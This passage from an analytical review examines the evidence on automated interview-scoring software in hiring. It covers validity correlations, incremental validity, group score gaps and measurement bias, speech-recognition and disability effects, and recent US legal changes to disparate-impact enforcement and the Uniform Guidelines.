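| Workers | Competencies scored | Design | Measure of performance | People | Correlation |
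|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health insurance sales, call centre | Drive for results | Predictive | Revenue relative to marketing costs | 228 | .27 |
| Retail call centre | Five, including adaptability and service orientation | Predictive | Supervisors' evaluations, adherence to standards and customer surveys, combined | 165 | .23 |
| Insurance customer service, call centre | Five, including problem solving and team orientation | Concurrent | Customer satisfaction | 259 | .26 |
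| Maintenance workers in manufacturing | Safety and compliance | Predictive | Supervisor's rating | 292 | .20 |
| Insurance customer service, call centre | Composure and problem solving | Predictive | Supervisor's rating | 180 | .23 |

The average, weighted by sample size, is .24. Liff and colleagues made no corrections because they had little information about how the employers combined the scores with other selection tools.

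This evidence is respectable because four of the five studies are predictive and three did not rely only on supervisors' opinions to measure performance. But four of the five workforces are in call centres, where talking well is much of the job, so a score based on how people talk should do well there. The maintenance workers, the only other group, have the lowest correlation. The difference is small and could easily be due to chance or to the performance measure, which was a single question with three possible answers that supervisors completed three months after hiring.

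Liff and colleagues, most of them HireVue employees, describe the five employers but not how they chose them. All five correlations are statistically significant at the 1% level, which requires a correlation of about .20 in a sample of 165 people. If the company left out other studies that did not reach that level, the true average would be lower. Nothing in the paper suggests that it did, but readers can't rule it out. No independent team has published a comparable test.

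HireVue's white paper reports higher correlations, from .25 to .49, for six customers. Its custom models are trained to predict the customer's chosen outcome directly, rather than to imitate raters first. The .49 comes from 53,194 flight attendant applicants, but the outcome is "hiring outcomes", so it measures how well the software predicted who was hired, not job performance. The next highest is .42, for the sales of 380 representatives at a technology company. HireVue says it uses cross-validation to control overfitting, but doesn't state in its table of results whether the correlations come from people outside the training data. When a model has thousands of features and is trained on a few hundred employees, its correlations could be much higher for those employees than for new people.

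### Against human interviewers

Liff and colleagues cite a 2022 meta-analysis by Sackett and others, which found an average uncorrected correlation of .32 across 105 results for human-scored structured interviews. The software's .24 is lower, but Liff and colleagues fairly describe it as "in a comparable range". Campion concludes that machine learning predicts performance "as well as or better than existing hiring procedures". That is true of ability tests (.20) but not of structured interviews (.32).

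The gap of .08 might have causes other than the software. The jobs differ, the employers may have restricted the range of scores by different amounts, and nobody can ask follow-up questions in a recorded interview. No people scored the interviews at the five employers, so the study can't show whether human raters would have predicted performance better from the same answers. Liff and colleagues propose assigning applicants at random to live or recorded interviews and having both people and software score them. To distinguish .24 from .32 reliably, researchers would need about 2,100 people for each scoring method if each person were scored only one way.

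### What a correlation of .24 is worth

Suppose 1,000 people apply for 500 jobs, and half of them are "good performers", meaning they would perform better than the median applicant. An employer who hired by lottery would get about 250 good performers. The table shows what happens if the employer hires the top scorers instead, assuming that scores and performance both follow a bell curve.

| Correlation with performance | Good performers among hires, top half hired | Good performers among hires, top tenth hired |
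|---|---|---|
| 0 (lottery) | 50% | 50% |
| .24 (software) | 58% | 67% |
| .32 (structured interview, human scoring) | 60% | 72% |

With a validity of .24, the employer hires 289 good performers instead of 250. It also rejects 211 people who would have performed well. For a large employer, the 39 additional good performers may be worth a lot of money.

The example treats .24 as the correlation among all applicants. If range restriction and unreliable ratings had lowered this correlation, the software would predict performance better than the table shows. But even at .48, only 66% of the top-scoring half of applicants would be good performers.

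Software also saves raters' time, which strengthens the case for using it. Liff and colleagues estimate that an employer with 25,000 applicants a year would save about 12,500 hours if rating each applicant took half an hour. A somewhat weaker method can also lead to better hires than a stronger one if it can assess every applicant. Suppose 1,000 people apply for 100 jobs and interviewers have time to see only 200. If they pick 200 at random and hire the better half, about 60% of the hires will be good performers. If the software scores all 1,000 and the employer hires the top 100, about 67% will be.

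Ability tests and questionnaires can also score everybody cheaply, however, so the employer needs to know what an interview score would add to them.

### Incremental validity

Incremental validity is the improvement in prediction when an employer adds a score to the measures it already uses. It depends on how much the new score overlaps with the old ones. Say an employer has a test that correlates .24 with performance and is thinking of adding an interview score that also correlates .24:

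- If the two scores are unrelated, the best combination of them correlates .34 with performance.
- If they correlate .50 with each other, the combination reaches .28.
- If they correlate .80, it reaches .25, so the interview adds almost nothing.

Liff and colleagues tested the interview scores alone, so their results don't show which of these cases applies. *Automating Personality-Based Employment Interviews*, the working paper on typed chatbot interviews, provides the most relevant evidence. It tested whether the machine's trait scores improved predictions based on people's own personality questionnaires. The scores did not improve predictions of job performance for either the 130 students or the 88 working adults.

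The chatbot-based personality scores did improve the prediction of organisational citizenship, meaning helpful behaviour beyond one's own tasks, such as assisting colleagues. Seven of 20 tests (five traits, two groups of people, two scoring methods) were significant, when about one would be expected by chance. The gains ranged from 4% to 10% of the variance. But all the outcomes were self-reports from the same study. Someone who tells the chatbot about helping a colleague will probably also report doing so often on a questionnaire, so the two measures may record the same claim twice. The performance measure was also weak, as it consisted of three questions about how competent people thought they were.

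### Trait scores and grades

Hickman and colleagues tested their personality scores against academic outcomes as a first step towards workplace outcomes. Students in two of their samples reported their school and college grades and their SAT and ACT results, and models trained on other samples scored the students' interviews. All the grades and test results dated from before or at the time of the interview, so the study did not test whether the scores predict later outcomes.

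The table gives the lowest and highest of four correlations for each pair, two in each sample.

| Automated score | School grades | SAT verbal | SAT mathematics | ACT | College grades |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conscientiousness | .09 to .21 | .10 to .19 | −.05 to .02 | .09 to .22 | −.05 to .11 |
| Extraversion | .12 to .22 | −.03 to .12 | −.18 to −.02 | .10 to .18 | −.04 to .01 |
| Agreeableness | .10 to .14 | −.17 to .01 | −.25 to −.12 | −.18 to .09 | .02 to .09 |

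Hickman and colleagues count correlations above .10 as medium-sized, following a convention for this kind of research. A correlation of .10 explains 1% of the variance, and an employer who used such a score to hire the top half of applicants would raise the share of good performers from 50% to 53%.

Of the outcomes studied, college grades are the closest to performance in a current role, and the software predicted them worst. All five trait scores together explained only 1% to 2% of the variance in grades, which was not significant. Liff and colleagues incorrectly state that these scores predicted grades. The human ratings of conscientiousness that Hickman's team collected predicted grades slightly better, with correlations of .15 and .19 in the two samples.

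Students with higher agreeableness scores had done worse on the SAT mathematics test in every comparison. The same pattern appears in the students' own questionnaires (correlations of −.24 and −.21) and in the human ratings (−.24 and −.16), so the software did not create it. An employer who favoured agreeable applicants for a job that needed mathematics would be selecting slightly against mathematical ability.

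The negative link also complicates the evidence on incremental validity. When Hickman and colleagues added the automated scores to the self-reports and human ratings, the variance explained rose significantly for only two outcomes, and only in one of the two samples. The gains were 2% to 3% for school grades and 6% to 7% for SAT mathematics. The larger gain comes partly from higher agreeableness and extraversion scores predicting lower SAT mathematics scores, and variance explained does not show the direction of a relationship.

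### Trait scores and later job performance

No study has shown that automated personality scores from interviews predict how people later perform at work. Campion, who favours machine learning in hiring, reached that conclusion in his 2025 review, and nobody appears to have shown it since. The closest attempt, by Stevenor and colleagues, used supervisors' ratings of 25 people and found no significant result.

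Other recent work assumes that scores inferred from video or speech predict job performance. *Assessing personality traits and interview performance from asynchronous video interviews* (2025), which introduces a contest built on the AVI-Personality recordings, says that such assessments help to predict future job performance, but the participants applied for a simulated job and never did the work. The full title of the study by Pentland and colleagues refers to measures of job performance, but their prototype estimates general mental ability, which they treat as an indicator of performance. If an interview score correlates .50 with ability, ability correlates .20 with performance ratings, and the score is related to the ratings only through ability, the score will correlate only .10 with the ratings.

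The evidence is broader for other written and spoken material. Campion lists studies in which software scores of teachers' job applications, and of open-ended assessment answers from managers, technical staff and warehouse workers, predicted supervisors' ratings, turnover or both. Those results support scoring what people say about their work, but not inferring traits from it.

In June, Hirevue (2026) launched a voice-based AI interviewer that holds "dynamic" interviews, promising recruiters "predictive insight". The correlations at the five employers came from a different procedure, in which applicants recorded answers to fixed questions, so the new product needs its own evidence.

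### If a score predicts, does it matter what it measures?

An employer could answer most of the doubts about traits and competencies by saying that they don't matter, because it wants people who will do the job well. If high scorers do it better, the score is useful, whether it reflects dependability, fluency or something unidentified. Prediction is also easy to test, whereas people can argue indefinitely about what a score measures. For this employer, an unexplained score that correlates .24 with performance is more useful than a well-validated trait measure that correlates .10.

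The argument is sound within limits, and it is strongest when an employer uses one unnamed score for one job and keeps checking it against job performance. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of .24, the employer needs performance data on about 134 hires in the same job. A call centre can collect that much data, but a firm that hires six accountants a year can't and has to rely on evidence from elsewhere.

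Evidence from one job applies to another only if there is some reason to expect the same result, so it matters which construct the score measures. Suppose a score predicts telephone sales because it rewards fluent speech. If the firm moves its sales to online chat, the score may stop predicting performance, and an employer who doesn't know why it worked has no warning. The score may also stop working if applicants learn which cues raise it. HireVue's study doesn't test the separate competency labels, because at three of the five employers the score was an average of several competencies. A vendor could test the labels by checking whether the competencies that a job analysis identifies as relevant predict performance better than the others.

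Job relatedness is a harder objection to judge, because a correlation with performance is one of the two usual ways to show that a score is job related. The other is to show that the content of the assessment matches the content of the job. But the correlation is only as good as the measure of performance. Revenue per marketing dollar depends partly on which customers a salesperson gets to call, and customer satisfaction depends partly on the company's prices. Hickman and colleagues therefore want employers to establish that the attribute matters for the job before testing whether the score predicts performance. Liff and colleagues carried out a job analysis at each employer before choosing the competencies.

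The fairness objection is the most serious, because a biased measure of performance can make a worthless score look valid. Suppose supervisors rate men, on average, half a standard deviation above women who work equally well, and half the workers are men. A model that only detected whether the speaker was a man would correlate .24 with the ratings, the same as the average correlation in HireVue's study. HireVue's result is unlikely to have arisen this way, since its scores differed little on average between the groups it compared. But a model trained directly on supervisors' ratings could easily learn to predict them from gender if no one checked what it was measuring.

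## Fairness: score gaps, measurement bias and predictive bias

Checking whether a score is fair means comparing groups of applicants, and people often confuse four different comparisons.

| Concept | What it means | What an employer needs to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in averages | One group scores higher than another on average | Scores for each group |
| Adverse impact | One group passes at a substantially lower rate | Decisions for each group |
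| Measurement bias | People with the same standing on the trait get different scores depending on their group | An independent measure of the trait |
| Predictive bias | The score over- or under-predicts how well one group will do the job | Performance data for both groups |

Score gaps, measurement bias and predictive bias can each occur without the others. Suppose an employer scores applicants for dependability, the scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, and the women who apply are on average 5 points more dependable than the men.

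- If the software scores everyone accurately, the averages differ by 5 points and there is no measurement bias.
- If the pass mark is low enough that 95% of the women pass, about 87% of the men pass too. The averages differ, but most people would not call this adverse impact.
- If the software gives a negative weight to high-pitched voices and so takes 5 points off the women's scores, the averages become equal and both groups pass at the same rate. But a typical woman now scores 5 points lower than an equally dependable man, which is measurement bias.
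- If the job also rewards experience, older hires may do better than younger hires with the same score. The software could measure dependability perfectly for both age groups and still under-predict the older group's performance.

The third case matters most for what follows, because a vendor that reports only group averages would describe that software as fair.

### The four-fifths rule

In the United States, the usual rule of thumb for adverse impact is that a group's selection rate should be at least four-fifths (80%) of the rate for the group that passes most often. The result depends on the pass mark as well as on the scores. The table shows this for two groups whose scores follow a bell curve, with one group's average 0.20 standard deviations below the other's (*d* = 0.20). The last column repeats the calculation for a smaller gap.

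| Higher-scoring group: share who pass | Lower-scoring group: share who pass, *d* = 0.20 | Ratio, *d* = 0.20 | Ratio, *d* = 0.14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 63% | .90 | .93 |
| 50% | 42% | .84 | .89 |
| 30% | 23% | .78 | .84 |
| 10% | 7% | .69 | .78 |

Psychologists conventionally call a gap of 0.20 small. With that gap, an employer that passes half of the higher-scoring group meets the rule, but one that passes 30% fails it. A vendor therefore can't promise that its scores will have no adverse impact without knowing how selective the employer is.

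Combining jobs can also hide unequal pass rates. Suppose 50% of men and 30% of women pass for one job, 30% of men and 50% of women pass for another, and all four groups are the same size. The pooled rate is 40% for both sexes, although each job fails badly on its own, with a ratio of 0.6. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026), a study of hiring models in general, avoids this by calculating the ratio separately for each of 1,746 positions.

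### Gaps in HireVue's scores

The largest set of results by group comes from the HireVue competency models that Liff and colleagues built from transcripts. Across 15 competencies, the gaps ranged from −.14 to .06. A negative gap means the group scored lower than its comparison group (White applicants, men, or people under 40). The table gives simple averages over the 15 competencies, calculated from the published results.

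| Group | Average gap, human raters | Average gap, software | Range, software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | −.02 | .02 | .00 to .05 |
| Asian applicants | −.08 | −.04 | −.13 to .06 |
| Black applicants | .02 | −.05 | −.13 to .02 |
| Hispanic applicants | −.04 | −.06 | −.14 to .02 |
| Applicants aged 40 or over | −.03 | −.02 | −.04 to .00 |

These gaps are small. With a gap of −.05, the lower-scoring group would pass at about 91% of the other group's rate even if an employer took only the top tenth.

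Liff and colleagues describe the software's gaps as comparable to the human raters' or smaller. This is accurate for the size of the gaps, but their direction changed for Black applicants. The raters gave Black applicants higher average scores than White applicants on 8 of the 15 competencies, while the software gave them lower average scores on 14. For composure, the gap went from .05 in their favour to .13 against them. Some of the change may come from the sample, since the software scored many more applicants than the raters did (for adaptability, 23,952 White applicants against 1,449). Liff and colleagues don't discuss the change.

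The group labels are also uncertain. The employers hadn't shared applicants' demographic data, so the team used software to guess each person's gender, race and age from a still image from the video. In an earlier study, that software was right 99% of the time for gender, 91% for age and 87% for race or ethnicity. Such mistakes make gaps look smaller. If 13% of the people in each of two equal groups were labeled as members of the other group, a true gap of .20 would look like a gap of about .15.

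For four of the five employers in the job-performance studies, the researchers had larger gaps to report:

| Applicants | Women | Black applicants | Hispanic applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health insurance sales | −.14 | .10 | .08 |
| Retail call centre | −.11 | −.06 | −.06 |
| Maintenance | .06 | −.20 | −.14 |
| Insurance customer service | −.09 | .09 | −.01 |

Liff and colleagues write that the confidence intervals included zero in 12 of their 14 comparisons, which would mean that nearly all the gaps could be due to chance. In their table, the intervals include zero in nine comparisons and exclude it for women at three employers and for Black applicants at two.

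The maintenance result is the most worrying. The score came from a single question about safety, and the gap between Black and White applicants was .20, the same as in the four-fifths example above. An employer that passed 30% of the White applicants would therefore probably fail the rule. In the larger pool, the gap for the same competency was only .06. Employers need to calculate the gaps among their own applicants, because a vendor's average can be misleading.

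### When software and recruiters disagree

Avery, Ip and colleagues (2026), in *A Brave New World of Hiring*, ran a field experiment with applicants for three technology jobs in the United States. Professional recruiters scored 1,019 recorded interviews, and so did a widely used commercial tool that processes only the transcript. The researchers don't name the tool, but its method closely resembles the one Liff and colleagues describe. Of the applicants, 59% were men and 32% belonged to what the researchers call underrepresented minorities, mainly Black and Hispanic people.

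| | Women compared with men | Minority applicants compared with others | Men among the top quarter | Minority applicants among the top quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | .25 | .19 | 48% | 37% |
| Recruiters | −.11 | −.14 | 63% | 30% |

The software favoured women and minority applicants, while the recruiters tended to favour men and non-minority applicants. The recruiters' gap between men and women was not statistically significant (*p* = .08).

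Avery and colleagues present the software's more diverse shortlist as a benefit, but the software did worse than the recruiters under the four-fifths rule, which also protects men. Men reached the software's top quarter at about 64% of the women's rate, and its top tenth at about 51%. Women reached the recruiters' top quarter at about 85% of the men's rate, which meets the rule.

None of this shows which set of scores was more accurate. The women who applied may have given better answers, in which case the recruiters were biased against them, or the software may have given higher scores for a way of talking unrelated to the jobs. The software predicted later success in the job market better than the recruiters, which is some evidence in its favour.

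Asynchronous interviews also changed which applicants remained to be scored. Of those invited to record answers, 40% did so, whereas 85% of a comparison group continued when asked only to confirm their interest. Women were 5.1 percentage points less likely than men to complete a recorded interview, but equally likely to continue in the comparison group. An employer can therefore end up with fewer female candidates even if the tool scores women generously, and group averages from completed interviews would not show this.

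### How a model can widen its raters' gap

Koutsoumpis and colleagues checked their personality and performance models for differences by age, gender and attractiveness. They found some instances of bias. In particular, the software's scores often favoured women more than the ratings did.

Training can widen the standardized gap between women and men even if the model learns nothing about gender beyond what is in the ratings. Suppose raters score women 0.30 standard deviations higher than men, and the model's scores correlate .60 with the ratings. If the model is well calibrated, the standard deviation of its scores will be only about 60% of that of the ratings. If it also reproduces the full gap in points, *d* rises from 0.30 to 0.30/0.60, or 0.50. Something like this probably also happened in the study of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, where women's lead on extraversion was larger in the trained network's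 scores than in the observers' ratings.

A wider score gap between groups matters when an employer ranks people and takes the top few, because selection depends on the gap relative to the spread of scores.

### Words, voice and face

Booth, Hickman and colleagues (2021), in *Bias and Fairness in Multimodal Machine Learning*, tested which parts of a recording introduce gender differences into the software's scores. They collected mock interviews for a general team-leader role from 733 people, mostly students, and had trained assistants rate how hireable each person seemed. They then selected 262 men and 262 women with almost identical average ratings, so any sizeable gender gap in the software's scores has to come from the modelling.

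Researchers trained separate models on words, voice and face, and one model on all three. They also trained models to predict each person's gender from the same features, to see how much information about gender the features contain.

| Input | Correlation with hireability ratings | Correlation for women minus correlation for men | Selection ratio, top 10% chosen | Guessing gender (.50 is chance, 1 is perfect) |
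|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words | .45 | .04 | .87 | .73 |
| Voice | .35 | .07 | .87 | .99 |
| Face | .16 | .15 | .52 | .79 |
| All three | .46 | .09 | .76 | .98 |

Adding voice and face data to words raised the correlation by only .01 and lowered the selection ratio from .87 to .76. Booth and colleagues conclude that combining inputs without correction adds almost no accuracy and makes the scores less fair.

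The part about accuracy is convincing, but the evidence on fairness is weaker than it looks. The study's ratio divides the smaller selection rate by the larger, so it can't exceed 1, and chance alone lowers it. If a lottery chose 52 of these 524 people, the ratio would average about .82 and would fall below .80 nearly half the time. The .76 for all three inputs is therefore well within what chance would produce. Only the face model's .52 is hard to attribute to chance, since a lottery would give a ratio that low less than 3% of the time.

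The differences in correlation have a similar problem. For the model with all three inputs, women's scores were more accurate in all 100 trials. But the trials reshuffled the same 524 people, so they are weak evidence about a new sample, and with 262 people in each group, a difference of up to about .14 could easily be due to chance. Booth and colleagues also cite an earlier study by Muralidhar and others that found better accuracy for men.

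Equal correlations across groups wouldn't rule out measurement bias. If software took ten points off every woman's score, the correlation among women would stay the same.

### Training a model to have smaller gaps

Developers have several ways to reduce gaps, and each has a cost.

Booth and colleagues tried two ways to reduce bias. The first, gender norming, compares each person's features only with those of their own gender, so a woman's pitch is judged against other women's. It left accuracy unchanged and raised the selection ratio for all three inputs from .76 to .81. However, US law has banned this kind of adjustment of test scores by group since 1991. Norming also let a model guess gender from the word features almost perfectly (.99, up from .73), probably because people who never used a particular word got slightly different values depending on whether they were compared with men or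 with women.

The second method removed the features that best predicted gender, ten at a time, until a model could no longer predict gender from the rest. This left only 8 of the 125 voice features and none of the 250 visual ones. The ratio rose to .87 and the difference in accuracy between men and women disappeared, but the correlation with the hireability ratings fell from .46 to .38.

Liff and colleagues used a less drastic method that adds a penalty during training. Their version keeps prediction errors and weights small, as ridge regression does, but also penalises differences between groups. A number called β sets the strength of this added penalty. At β = 0, the gaps have no effect on training. As β rises, training shifts weight away from features on which the groups differ, which reduces the gaps but also loses some accuracy.

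A toy model with two uncorrelated features illustrates the trade-off between predicting raters' marks and narrowing the score gap between groups. Use of planning words correlates .40 with the marks, and both groups use them equally. Use of long words correlates .20 with the marks, and one group uses them half a standard deviation more. The weight on planning words stays at .40 while the weight on long words varies.

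| Weight on long words | Correlation with raters | Gap between groups |
|---|---|---|
| .20 (no penalty) | .45 | .22 |
| .10 | .44 | .12 |
| 0 | .40 | 0 |

Removing nearly half of the score gap lowers the correlation by .01, but removing the rest lowers it by four times as much. This is why a penalty can work better than deleting features.

For the HireVue models, two psychologists reviewed the trade-off for each competency and chose β by judgment, with values from 0.1 for composure and dependability to 7 for communication. Liff and colleagues say the loss of agreement with raters was minimal, but the article gives no figures for the models without the penalty, so readers can't tell how much the penalty reduced accuracy or how large the gaps were without it.

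Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on why the gap exists. If raters marked one group down unfairly, or the feature is irrelevant to the job, then lower agreement with raters may not make predictions of job performance any worse and could even improve them. If the groups in a particular applicant pool really do differ on the competency, forcing their averages together creates measurement bias, as in the dependability example, where equal averages hid a bias against women. The penalty depends only on the size of the gap, so it is the same in both cases.

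Defenders can reply that the gaps are small, that the ratings are too noisy to show which small gaps are real, and that a slight loss of agreement is acceptable if it means excluding fewer people. That seems right for a first-round screen with a lenient pass mark. It is less persuasive when the employer presents the score as a measurement of the person, because the developer has then adjusted the measurement to get a particular result.

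The penalty also works only for the applicants in the training data and the groups the developer included. The .20 gap among maintenance applicants appeared despite the penalty. Liff and colleagues applied it to gender, race and age, so it does not address gaps for disabled applicants or people with a regional accent.

### Looking for bias behind the gaps

Testing for measurement bias requires a measure of the trait that doesn't share the software's errors. Booth and colleagues treat the raters' scores as the truth, so a model that reproduced the raters' prejudices would count as unbiased.

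In Virginia Tech's *AI algorithms can add objectivity in assessing job applicants*, Hickman argues that automation can treat applicants equally regardless of the interviewer's tiredness or the applicant's gender, race, attractiveness or glasses. He is right about tiredness, but the rest doesn't follow, because a model can learn from raters who noticed those characteristics. Retorio's scores also changed when journalists darkened a video of a Black woman. Hickman says researchers still need to investigate whether the method causes adverse impact.

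The mental ability test in AVI-Personality is a better benchmark because it has right answers. Researchers could check whether people with the same test score get the same inferred ability regardless of group. But Zhang and colleagues had only 73 Black, 46 Hispanic and 30 Asian participants. The margin of error would be about ±.25 for the gap between Black and White participants and about ±.37 for the gap between Asian and White participants, so a difference large enough to fail the four-fifths rule could go unnoticed.

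The standard test for predictive bias fits one equation to everyone:

performance = a + b × score + c × group + e × (score × group)

If c isn't zero, people from the two groups with the same score perform differently, so a common pass mark underestimates one group's performance. If e isn't zero, the score predicts performance better in one group than in the other.

Liff and colleagues didn't run this test at any of the five employers. Avery and colleagues came closest. They looked up the applicants on LinkedIn about a year later. Applicants who had scored one standard deviation higher with the software were 7.2 percentage points more likely to have a new job or role (3.9 points for the recruiters' scores). They found no gender or ethnic differences in how well the scores predicted this outcome, which tests the last term in the equation.

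This result is only partly reassuring. With about 800 people in the analysis, the effects for men and women would have to differ by roughly 7 points, as much as the whole effect, for the difference to be statistically significant. A score that worked half as well for women would probably have passed this test. Even if the score predicts equally well for both groups, there could still be the other kind of predictive bias, in which one group consistently does better than its scores predict.

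The outcome may be biased too, because other employers decide who gets a new job. If they discriminate, a biased score will look accurate.

### Accents, dialects and the transcript

Systems that score only words depend on speech recognition, and recognisers make more mistakes with some speakers than with others. The best-known evidence is a 2020 study led by Allison Koenecke at Stanford University, which tested recognisers from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on recorded interviews with Black and White Americans. On average, the recognisers got 35% of words wrong for Black speakers and 19% for White speakers. Recognisers have improved considerably since then, so the size of the gap is probably out of date, but a vendor would have to measure its own recogniser to know whether the gap has closed.

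Most models will hardly be affected if the transcription program drops "the" or "um", but scores suffer when it garbles the words that carry the evidence, such as "I reconciled the accounts", or loses whole phrases and makes the answer look short. If every ten percentage points of word errors lowered a score by .1 standard deviations, the 16-point difference in Koenecke's study would open a gap of .16 standard deviations. An employer whose cutoff admitted the top 10% of the better-recognised group would then admit only about 7.5% of the other.

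Training can also make bias worse. If raters mark people down for a strong accent, and the speech recogniser makes characteristic errors in transcribing those people's answers, the model can learn to associate those errors with low marks. Accent would then affect the score even though the model never processes the audio.

Studies of interview scoring give only indirect, conflicting evidence about how much transcription errors lower some groups' scores. Liff's raters heard the answers, while the software had a transcript from a commercial speech recogniser. Black applicants did slightly worse with the software than with the raters, as we would expect if transcription errors lowered their scores, but Asian applicants did slightly better. In the field experiment by Avery and colleagues, minority applicants did clearly better with the transcript-only software than with recruiters who heard them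 speak. That is hard to reconcile with a large transcription penalty, at least among people applying for technology jobs. The recruiters' reactions to accents may also have affected scores more than transcription errors did.

A vendor could directly test how transcription errors affect scores by having people correct the transcripts of several hundred answers from speakers of different dialects, scoring both versions, and reporting the average change for each group. Any difference would come from the recogniser, because everything else about the answer is the same. Non-native speakers need a separate test.

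### Disabled applicants

Several common cues put disabled people at a disadvantage for reasons unrelated to the trait being measured. A person who stammers speaks more slowly and pauses more, and the Hickman team's extraversion models gave higher scores for fast speech. Some autistic people speak in an even tone or look away from the camera, which a model using voice and face may score as low warmth. Facial paralysis changes the muscle movements that such software measures. A deaf person who speaks may have an accent that speech recognisers handle badly, and one who signs produces no speech to transcribe.

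Scoring only the words removes some of these problems but not all. An autistic applicant may answer "tell me about a time you worked in a team" literally and briefly, and short answers tend to score low.

There are almost no data on how large these effects are. Liff, Booth, Avery and their colleagues all compare scores by gender, and two of the three teams also compare them by race, but none reports a result for disabled applicants. The effects are hard to measure with ordinary studies because few applicants belong to any one disability group. About 2% of US adults are autistic, for example, so detecting a gap of half a standard deviation would take a pool of about 1,600 applicants, which would include about 32 autistic people and a large comparison group. Detecting a gap of .20 standard deviations would take nearly 10,000 applicants. Both pool sizes assume that every autistic applicant discloses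 being autistic, and many wouldn't tell an employer.

An average for "disabled applicants" wouldn't help much either, because a blind applicant and one who stammers face different obstacles. Developers would learn more by recruiting people with a particular condition and comparing their automated scores with the judgments of experts who assessed them by another method.

Until that work exists, protection depends mostly on accommodations, such as accurate captions, typed answers, more time or an interview with a person. An accommodation should remove an obstacle without changing what the interview measures. Replacing speech with typing is fine for a score meant to reflect problem solving, but it changes the construct if the job requires clear speaking. Applicants also need to know what the software uses to ask for the right change. Someone who stammers has no reason to request an alternative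 unless she has been told that speaking rate counts.

In October, the ACLU (2026), a US civil liberties organisation, asked California's civil rights agency to investigate the testing company Criteria. The complaint is mainly about Emotify, a test of emotional skill in which applicants match pictures of facial expressions to emotions, and not about software that infers traits from video. The ACLU argues that Emotify closely resembles tests that clinicians use to diagnose autism, and so may screen out qualified autistic people. It also objects to Criteria's AI-based video interviewing and proctoring tools, arguing that such technology can work less well for disabled applicants, people with accents, and Black, Latine and Indigenous speakers.

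An earlier complaint, which the same organisation and its partners filed in March 2025, directly involved a recorded interview. A Deaf Indigenous woman who worked for the software company Intuit had applied for a promotion through HireVue's platform. According to the complaint, she asked for human-made captions, but Intuit refused, and after rejecting her it advised her to practise active listening. Intuit denied the allegations and said it provides reasonable accommodations to all applicants. HireVue's chief executive said the complaint was based on a mistake, because Intuit had not used HireVue's AI-based assessment in that interview.

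If HireVue is right, the case isn't evidence about automated scoring. The complaint about captions would still stand, because an applicant who can't follow the question gives a worse answer whether a person or a program scores it. Comparing scores by group might show that applicants like her did badly, but only checking the interview itself would show why.

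## Legal demands for evidence and what a sufficient file contains

A rejected applicant can't run any of the checks described so far, because the employer holds the scores and the vendor holds the model. Unless the employer and vendor volunteer the evidence, someone with legal authority has to compel them to produce it. In the United States, the federal government has been giving up much of that role.

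### When US federal law calls for validation

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 is the main US law against employment discrimination. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the Supreme Court held that it covers neutral-looking requirements as well as deliberate bias. Duke Power had required a high school education or a passing score on a general intelligence test. Both requirements excluded Black workers at a higher rate than White workers, and neither was significantly related to job performance. Lawyers call this kind of discrimination disparate impact.

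According to the Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), an opinion by the Justice Department's legal advisers, a disparate-impact case has three steps. For an interview score they would look like this:

1. The applicant shows that the score itself, and not some other part of the hiring process, caused the difference between groups.
2. The employer shows that the score is job related for the position and consistent with business necessity.
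3. The applicant can still win by showing that the employer refused an equally effective alternative with a smaller difference.

Validity evidence comes in at step 2. In 1978 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, and three other federal bodies issued the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures to explain what that evidence should be. Under the Guidelines, a procedure with adverse impact counted as discriminatory unless the employer had validated it in one of three ways:

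- criterion-related: data show that scores correlate with important parts of the work
- content: the assessment is a representative sample of the job
- construct: the assessment measures a characteristic that matters for doing the job well

The agencies also considered 34 items of documentation essential for a criterion-related study, 19 for a content study and 25 for a construct study. The criterion-related items include a full description of the performance measure, the average and spread of scores, and any correction for unreliability or range restriction. Readers of HireVue's validity claims have often lacked these details.

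The Guidelines did not require a validity study where there was no adverse impact, so an employer who picked applicants by lottery would never have needed one. This is a serious gap for trained software, because a developer can penalise group differences during training, as HireVue does, and so remove the legal reason to check whether the scores are valid.

### Where federal enforcement stands

In April 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, directing federal agencies to stop using disparate-impact liability as far as possible. The EEOC had made AI in hiring an enforcement priority, but Seyfarth Shaw's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026) notes that the order makes it hard for the agency to act on technology that discriminates unintentionally.

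On 9 June 2026 the Office of Legal Counsel went further and concluded that the Guidelines are unconstitutional because they push employers to make decisions by race to avoid lawsuits. On its reading of Title VII, courts should presume that a test is job-related, and an employer is liable only if no link to the job is plausible. The Justice Department gives aptitude tests and SAT scores as examples of what employers may use. Decades of research support the presumption for aptitude tests, but it is much weaker for an interview score, because nobody can tell from the questions what the model gives weight to. An interview score with no correlation with performance might meet this standard if an employer could plausibly have believed it was job-related.

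Courts may not agree with the opinion. Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026) notes that the opinion lacks the force of law, so employers can still be liable, and Zheliabovskii (2026), in *DOJ Opinion Calls Disparate Impact Theory Unconstitutional*, adds that private plaintiffs can still sue. Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* reports that former equal-employment officials object that the opinion relies on a concurrence by Justice Scalia that no other justice joined, and that it ignores how the majority in the same case reconciled the two halves of Title VII. The opinion also doesn't cover age discrimination or the Americans with Disabilities Act, which has its own job-relatedness test for criteria that screen out disabled people.

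Agencies acted on it anyway. The federal personnel office, OPM, removed the Guidelines from its own hiring rules but still required employment practices to be job related, professionally developed and based on sound job analysis. SHRM's *EEOC Rescinds Longstanding Employee Selection Guidelines* (2026) reports that in December the EEOC approved a final rule rescinding the Guidelines. The vote was 2–1 on 8 December, according to TrustList's *EEOC votes to rescind the Uniform Guidelines and the four-fifths rule*, which adds that liability for disparate impact under Title VII remains. Before the vote, the National Law Review reported that the agency expected the change to take effect in January 2027 and that it would not affect how other agencies apply the Guidelines. On the day of the vote, the EEOC also voted to stop collecting large employers' annual figures on the race and sex of their workers.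 Investigators had used these figures to spot patterns worth pursuing, according to NPR's *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule requiring companies to report workers' race* (2026).

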